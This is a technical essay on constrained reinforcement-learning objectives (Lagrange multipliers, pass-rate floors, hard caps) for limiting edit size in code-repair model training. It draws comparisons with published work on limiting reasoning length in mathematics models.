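
A penalty coefficient small enough to allow a 4,400-line migration hardly affects a one-line bug fix. With a constraint, the developer chooses a limit, and training sets the coefficient, or Lagrange multiplier.

The limit can apply to either side of the trade-off. If T is the test result and s the edit size, a developer can set:

- a **size limit**, which asks for the highest average T while the average s is at most B
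- a **pass-rate floor**, which asks for the smallest average s while the average T is at least τ

A size limit suits a team that knows how much code its reviewers can read, while a pass-rate floor suits one that has decided how large a drop in the pass rate it will accept.

### From a limit to a reward

The Lagrangian for a size limit takes the average test result and subtracts λ times the amount by which edits exceed the limit:

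average T − λ(average s − B) = average of (T − λs) + λB.

The last term is the same whatever the model does. At any given λ, the model therefore trains on the familiar reward T − λs. The new part is an update to λ after each batch, with a step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured average s − B)).

Suppose the multiplier is 0.2, the step size is 1 and the limit on the average edit penalty is 0.10. If a batch averages 0.25, the new multiplier is 0.2 + (0.25 − 0.10) = 0.35. If the next batch averages 0.06, the multiplier falls to 0.31. It can't go below zero, because a negative multiplier would reward large edits.

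For a pass-rate floor, training minimises average s + μ(τ − average T). That is the same as maximising the average of μT − s, and the update is

μ ← max(0, μ + η(τ − measured pass rate)).

Dividing the reward by μ gives T − s/μ, so a μ of 5 corresponds to a penalty coefficient of 0.2. If the pass-rate floor is 80%, a batch passes 74% and the step size is 10, μ rises to 5.6 and the coefficient falls to 0.18, so the penalty on edit size weakens when the model passes too few tasks. μ shouldn't start at zero, because the reward would then be −s and an empty edit would score highest.

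### What a stated limit adds

*Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a derivation showing that a fixed coefficient acts as a multiplier that stays constant throughout training. Training finds a good model for that coefficient but doesn't check the result against a limit. The developer learns the average edit size only at the end and may have to retrain with another coefficient. With a constraint, the multiplier changes during training, so the search for a suitable value happens within one run.

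Once the multiplier settles, it also estimates how much the pass rate would rise per unit increase in the limit. At λ = 0.2, raising the limit from 0.10 to 0.15 should add about 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 to the pass rate, or one percentage point. A developer who finds that trade worthwhile can loosen the limit.

Limits are also easier to discuss than coefficients. A reviewer can have an opinion on "two unneeded lines per repair" or "no more than 5% of repairs over ten lines", but hardly on λ = 0.2. Published measurements can help in choosing a limit. For excess edit distance, a limit near 0.13 would require little improvement on what Zhu and colleagues achieved by prompting, while a limit of 0.05 would require about the same result as their trained 4B model.

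### How multiplier updates fail

The model takes many updates to respond to a new multiplier λ, which keeps rising in the meantime. As a result, λ can overshoot, penalize edits too heavily and then fall too late. Some oscillation can persist even with small steps. For example, a model might have one repair style that passes 60% of tasks with an average edit cost of 0.05 and another that passes 75% with an average of 0.20. Both get the same reward at λ = 1. If the limit is 0.10, the second style exceeds it and the first stays below it, so λ hovers around 1 while the model drifts between them. The edit cost may average 0.10 over the whole run, but the checkpoint the developer keeps could be well above or below that.

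If no model can meet the limit, the multiplier never stops growing. The standard theory assumes that this doesn't happen. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) states the usual assumption, a "Slater-type" condition, which roughly means that some model satisfies the limit with room to spare. A limit on the average change across all answers always meets this condition, because a model can return every program unchanged, though such a model wouldn't be useful.

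A limit on the average size of passing repairs may be a poor replacement for a hand-set coefficient. The Lagrangian for that limit gives the reward T × (1 − λ(s − B)), where T is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise, s is the edit cost, B is the limit, and λ is the multiplier. The size penalty therefore applies only to passing repairs. In a five-line function, the smallest possible fix has an edit cost of 0.2. If every training program were that short, a limit of 0.10 would be impossible to meet, and with a step size of 1, each update would add at least 0.10 to λ. After 100 updates from zero, λ would be at least 10, and a perfect one-line fix would score no more than a failure. An impossible pass-rate floor does less damage, because as its multiplier μ grows, the size penalty's coefficient 1/μ shrinks towards zero and training becomes ordinary test-only training.

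GRPO cancels the coefficient in groups where every answer passes, so any positive λ has the same effect there and the multiplier can only turn the penalty on or off. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a more general problem. If training combines the reward and the penalties before standardising them, changing one multiplier also changes the effective weight of everything else. In a small grid world where an agent was allowed to break each of two rules 1% of the time, this method pushed violations almost to zero even though the multipliers were small. With each part standardised separately, the agent used the allowance. In code training, combining them first could similarly keep edits far below the limit and possibly reduce the number of passes.

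Girgis and colleagues also convert the multipliers into weights that add up to 1, so none can grow without bound. That keeps training stable but doesn't guarantee that the model will meet the limit. They trained a driving model to stay on the drivable area in 99% of cases, and on difficult test scenes it did so in 92.8%. The version that combined rewards first reached only 88.7%, even though the multiplier for that rule had nearly all the weight.

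### Which answers the limit should cover

Suppose 60 of 100 bugs need two-line repairs that the model gets right 90% of the time, and the other 40 need ten-line repairs that it gets right 10% of the time. Attempting everything gives 58 passes and an average edit of 5.2 lines. A developer now sets a limit of three lines:

| Limit of three lines applies to | Hard bugs worth attempting | Passes |
|---|---|---|
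| The average over all answers | 18 of 40 | 55.8 |
| The average over passing answers | 40 of 40 | 58 |
| Every answer | none | 54 |

If the constraint applies to the average over all answers, the model can meet it with the fewest lost passes by leaving 22 hard bugs untouched, which saves 220 lines and loses 2.2 passes. No line in this example was unnecessary, so the model has met the constraint exactly as the developer set it, but by attempting fewer fixes rather than by reducing over-editing.

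Counting only passing answers removes this incentive, because failed attempts no longer use up the allowance. Here passing repairs average 2.6 lines, so the limit doesn't bind. But if the limit were 2.2 lines, a model that couldn't shorten its repairs would have to give up about 2.6 of its four hard successes.

A hard cap on edit size counts any larger edit as a failure. It needs no penalty coefficient, and it never scores a working repair within the cap below a failed one. But it gives the model no reason to shrink a three-line edit to one line if both fit within the cap, and it makes any bug whose fix must exceed the cap unsolvable.

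Some caps outside code repair have exceptions that would be useful here. In *STRIDE* (2026), a model that edits proteins earns one point for making between one and three changes and another for improving the protein. An empty edit therefore doesn't earn the first point, though a useless change still does. *DUET* (2026) limits how much an AI agent's prompt may change in each revision, but waives the limit for the first revision so that the prompt can be written from scratch. A cap on code edits would need a similar exemption for new features.

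### Nobody seems to have tried this on code edits

A search found no published example of training that uses a Lagrange multiplier to limit the size of code edits. The code-editing rewards in Zhong and colleagues' work and *BOOSTAPR* both fix the strength of the size penalty in advance, as does the reward in *AiXapply* (2026), which trains a small model to merge a proposed change into a full file. The *AiXapply* reward starts at 1 and loses 0.25 for each wrong line inside the target region and 0.35 for each line changed outside it, with a minimum of 0. By that formula, failing to make a needed one-line change would score 0.75, more than the 0.65 for making it correctly but also changing one line outside the region.

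The closest method is in *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which uses multipliers to correct code while a model is generating it. A further term discourages changes outside the region that needs correcting, but this term has a separate coefficient instead of a multiplier. The method involves no training on edit size.

EA-GRPO's group gate is the closest thing to a constraint in training. It resembles a pass-rate floor for each task, with a multiplier that is either on or off. The best threshold and coefficient still depend on the dataset, and Ke and colleagues left automatic tuning to future work. The evidence on whether a constraint could do that tuning comes from experiments on the length of mathematical reasoning.

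### A multiplier that tracks an average length

*LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) limited average answer length to a budget of B tokens and updated the multiplier with the rule given above, using length divided by B.

The first version penalised every answer in proportion to its length. On a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, accuracy during training fell from 40% to 8% and answers shrank to fewer than ten tokens before the model recovered. This is the most similar observed case to a collapse into empty edits. *Leash* (2025) describes a similar method and identifies the same danger, because an answer far below the target length earns a large bonus.

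LACONIC makes two changes to prevent this:

1. The penalty is λ × max(0, (length − B)/B), so all answers within the budget bear no penalty.
2. The multiplier has a ceiling of B/(L − B), where L is the maximum answer length. Below that ceiling, a correct answer of any permitted length scores higher than a short wrong one.

With a budget of 1,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the ceiling is 0.33. The same two changes would suit code. They would only partly protect against empty edits, because a failed repair above the limit would still score lower than unchanged code unless the penalty also had a gate.

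The researchers compared the moving multiplier with fixed ones on DeepScaleR-1.5B, a reasoning model that averaged 51.1% on four mathematics benchmarks with 5,176 tokens per answer. All the penalised runs had a budget of 1,000:

| Multiplier | Accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (correctness only) | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| Fixed at 0.001 | 46.8% | 3,396 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 45.6% | 2,897 |
| Fixed at 0.05 | 41.5% | 1,528 |
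| Adjusted during training | 47.1% | 1,643 |

The model trained with the adjusted multiplier was 5.5 points more accurate than the one trained with a fixed multiplier that gave answers of similar length. In theory a fixed coefficient can reach the same trade-off, so how the model gets there during training seems to matter. One likely reason is that the adjusted multiplier drops to zero whenever answers are within budget, and the model then trains on correctness alone. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tried only three fixed values, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

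How much accuracy the model loses still depends on the budget. Raising the budget from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens gave 50.3% accuracy with an answer length of 2,462 tokens. On the larger Qwen3-8B, correctness-only training gave 55.0% accuracy with an answer length of 2,042 tokens, and adding a budget of 1,000 tokens reduced these to 52.2% and 1,096 tokens.

Meeting the budget in training also didn't guarantee meeting it elsewhere. With the 2,000-token budget, answers averaged 1,556 tokens on the MATH benchmark and 3,976 on the harder AIME problems. An average limit is supposed to allow this variation, but a developer who promises reviewers small edits would need to check the limit on the tasks those reviewers see.

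Researchers disagree about how hard the multiplier is to tune. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, gave up on a continuously updated multiplier because they thought it needed carefully chosen learning rates and too many updates. LACONIC's accuracy varied by only 0.7 points when its step size changed tenfold, which weakens that objection for one small model and one kind of task.

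### Protecting accuracy and shortening the rest

Girgis and colleagues tested the other formulation on school mathematics. They made short answers the objective and required minimum rates of correct and properly formatted answers. For a 7-billion-parameter model, these were the results:

| Method | Accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO, without constraints | 76.8% | 127 |
| Constraints, rewards combined before standardising | 73.1% | 120 |
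| Constraints, each reward standardised separately | 88.7% | 257 |

The constraint protected accuracy only when the researchers standardised each reward separately. The answers were also twice as long, so the table shows a different balance between accuracy and length, not simply a better method. At 3 billion parameters, the lengths were much closer (330 tokens for GDPO and 350 for the separately standardised version), and accuracy rose from 77.0% to 80.2%.

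*AALC* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a schedule instead of a multiplier. Its length penalty stays close to zero until accuracy on a validation set approaches a target. If r is validation accuracy divided by the target, the penalty is the smaller of r¹²⁸ and the answer's length as a share of the maximum. The high power makes the penalty switch on abruptly, with a ceiling of about 0.001 at 95% of the target and about 0.28 at 99%.

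The target starts at 100% and moves towards the best validation accuracy so far, so nobody has to guess what accuracy the model can reach. If the best accuracy stayed at 70%, the model would come within 1% of the target after about 36 updates. The drawback is that the target depends only on the model's own best accuracy, so the schedule can't detect whether the penalty is stopping accuracy from rising further.

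That problem did not show up in the results. On the MATH benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 73.9% with 288 tokens per answer, compared with 73.0% and 395 tokens after training on correctness alone. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 82.8% with 271 tokens, compared with 82.9% and 557 tokens.

AALC still needs a hand-set coefficient, and the useful range was narrow. The researchers chose 0.000001. A value ten times smaller didn't shorten answers enough, and one ten times larger cut accuracy from 73% to 71%. Such a small coefficient can matter because GRPO standardises rewards. The narrow range may come from the small constant added to the standard deviation, which is also 0.000001 in some libraries.

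Gao and colleagues apply the floor to each question separately. Every question starts with a budget of 16,000 tokens. If at least 80% of the model's previous answers were correct, the budget shrinks by the gap between the longest and the median correct answer; otherwise it returns to 16,000. Tokens used on easy questions therefore never reduce the budget for hard ones, which avoids the main weakness of an average limit.

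### How well a plain cap works

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, used the simplest rule, which gave a score of zero to any answer over 4,000 tokens. Early in training, nearly half of the questions gave no signal because all 16 sampled answers scored zero, and most of those answers had run over the cap. Accuracy kept falling under ordinary GRPO.

They kept the cap and changed the training around it. They standardised rewards across the whole batch, relaxed GRPO's limit on how fast unlikely tokens can become more likely, and replaced questions on which every answer scored the same. Their 7-billion-parameter model went from 7,747 tokens per answer to 2,405, and accuracy rose on all five benchmarks. More elaborate length penalties with the same recipe only traded accuracy for length, with no overall improvement.

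They also tried two caps, 2,000 tokens for questions the model got right at least half the time and 4,000 for the rest. This shortened the 7B model's answers to 2,167 tokens. Accuracy changed little on most benchmarks but fell 1.7 points on AIME.

Three of these methods started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and all three teams tested it on the 2024 AIME problems:

| Method | Limit in training | Accuracy, before → after | Mean tokens, before → after |
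|---|---|---|---|
| LACONIC | average of 1,500 tokens | 30.0% → 24.2% | 15,218 → 5,140 |
| Gao and colleagues | separate budget for each question | 28.5% → 40.0% | 16,590 → 7,132 |
| DLER | 4,000 tokens for every answer | 29.8% → 34.4% | 16,916 → 3,551 |

The multiplier method scored lowest, but the multiplier is probably not the main reason, because ordinary GRPO with a 4,000-token maximum and no multiplier also fell to 25.8% in LACONIC's comparison. Although the teams trained for different lengths of time and with different settings, and AIME has only 30 problems a year, a crude cap with a good training recipe beat an adaptive penalty with an ordinary one. A developer who struggles with edit size may therefore gain more from changing how training standardises rewards than from adding a multiplier.

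### A needed edit has a minimum size

Gao and colleagues found that reasoning models' longest correct answers to a question were two to three times as long as their shortest, so there is a lot to cut. They concede that their method would fail if all correct answers had the same length, because cutting the token budget by one could drop accuracy from 100% to zero.

Once a model has stopped over-editing, bug repair leaves little room for shorter edits. Half the fixes in the main benchmark of Zhu and colleagues are one-token fixes, which can't be made any shorter. Li, Luo and colleagues saw a less strict version of this in mathematics, where accuracy held steady down to a certain average length on each benchmark and dropped sharply below it. A multiplier doesn't detect such a point, so if the limit is set below it, λ keeps rising and the model passes fewer tests in order to meet the limit.

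With five-line functions, an average edit cost of 0.10 amounts to half a line per program, so the model can meet it only by returning at least half of the programs unchanged. A hard cap can cause a similar problem, which dynamic sampling like DLER's would hide. If fixing a bug requires changing 12 lines and the cap is 10, every answer scores zero and the training software replaces the task, so the model never learns from it.

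Where a reference fix exists, limiting excess edit distance instead of total size avoids both problems. Training could then apply the penalty λ only to the excess above an allowance, and only for repairs that pass. Without a reference fix, a developer could adapt Gao and colleagues' method and tighten the limit on a task only while most of its repairs still pass and differ in size.

Mixed training data makes a single limit harder to use. A batch of 99 two-line repairs and one necessary 400-line refactor averages about six lines per edit. If the limit is three, the multiplier rises although no edit was too long, and the next batch of small repairs receives a larger penalty. Separate multipliers for repairs, refactors and new features would prevent this, but each would need its own limit and enough tasks in every batch to measure the average reliably.
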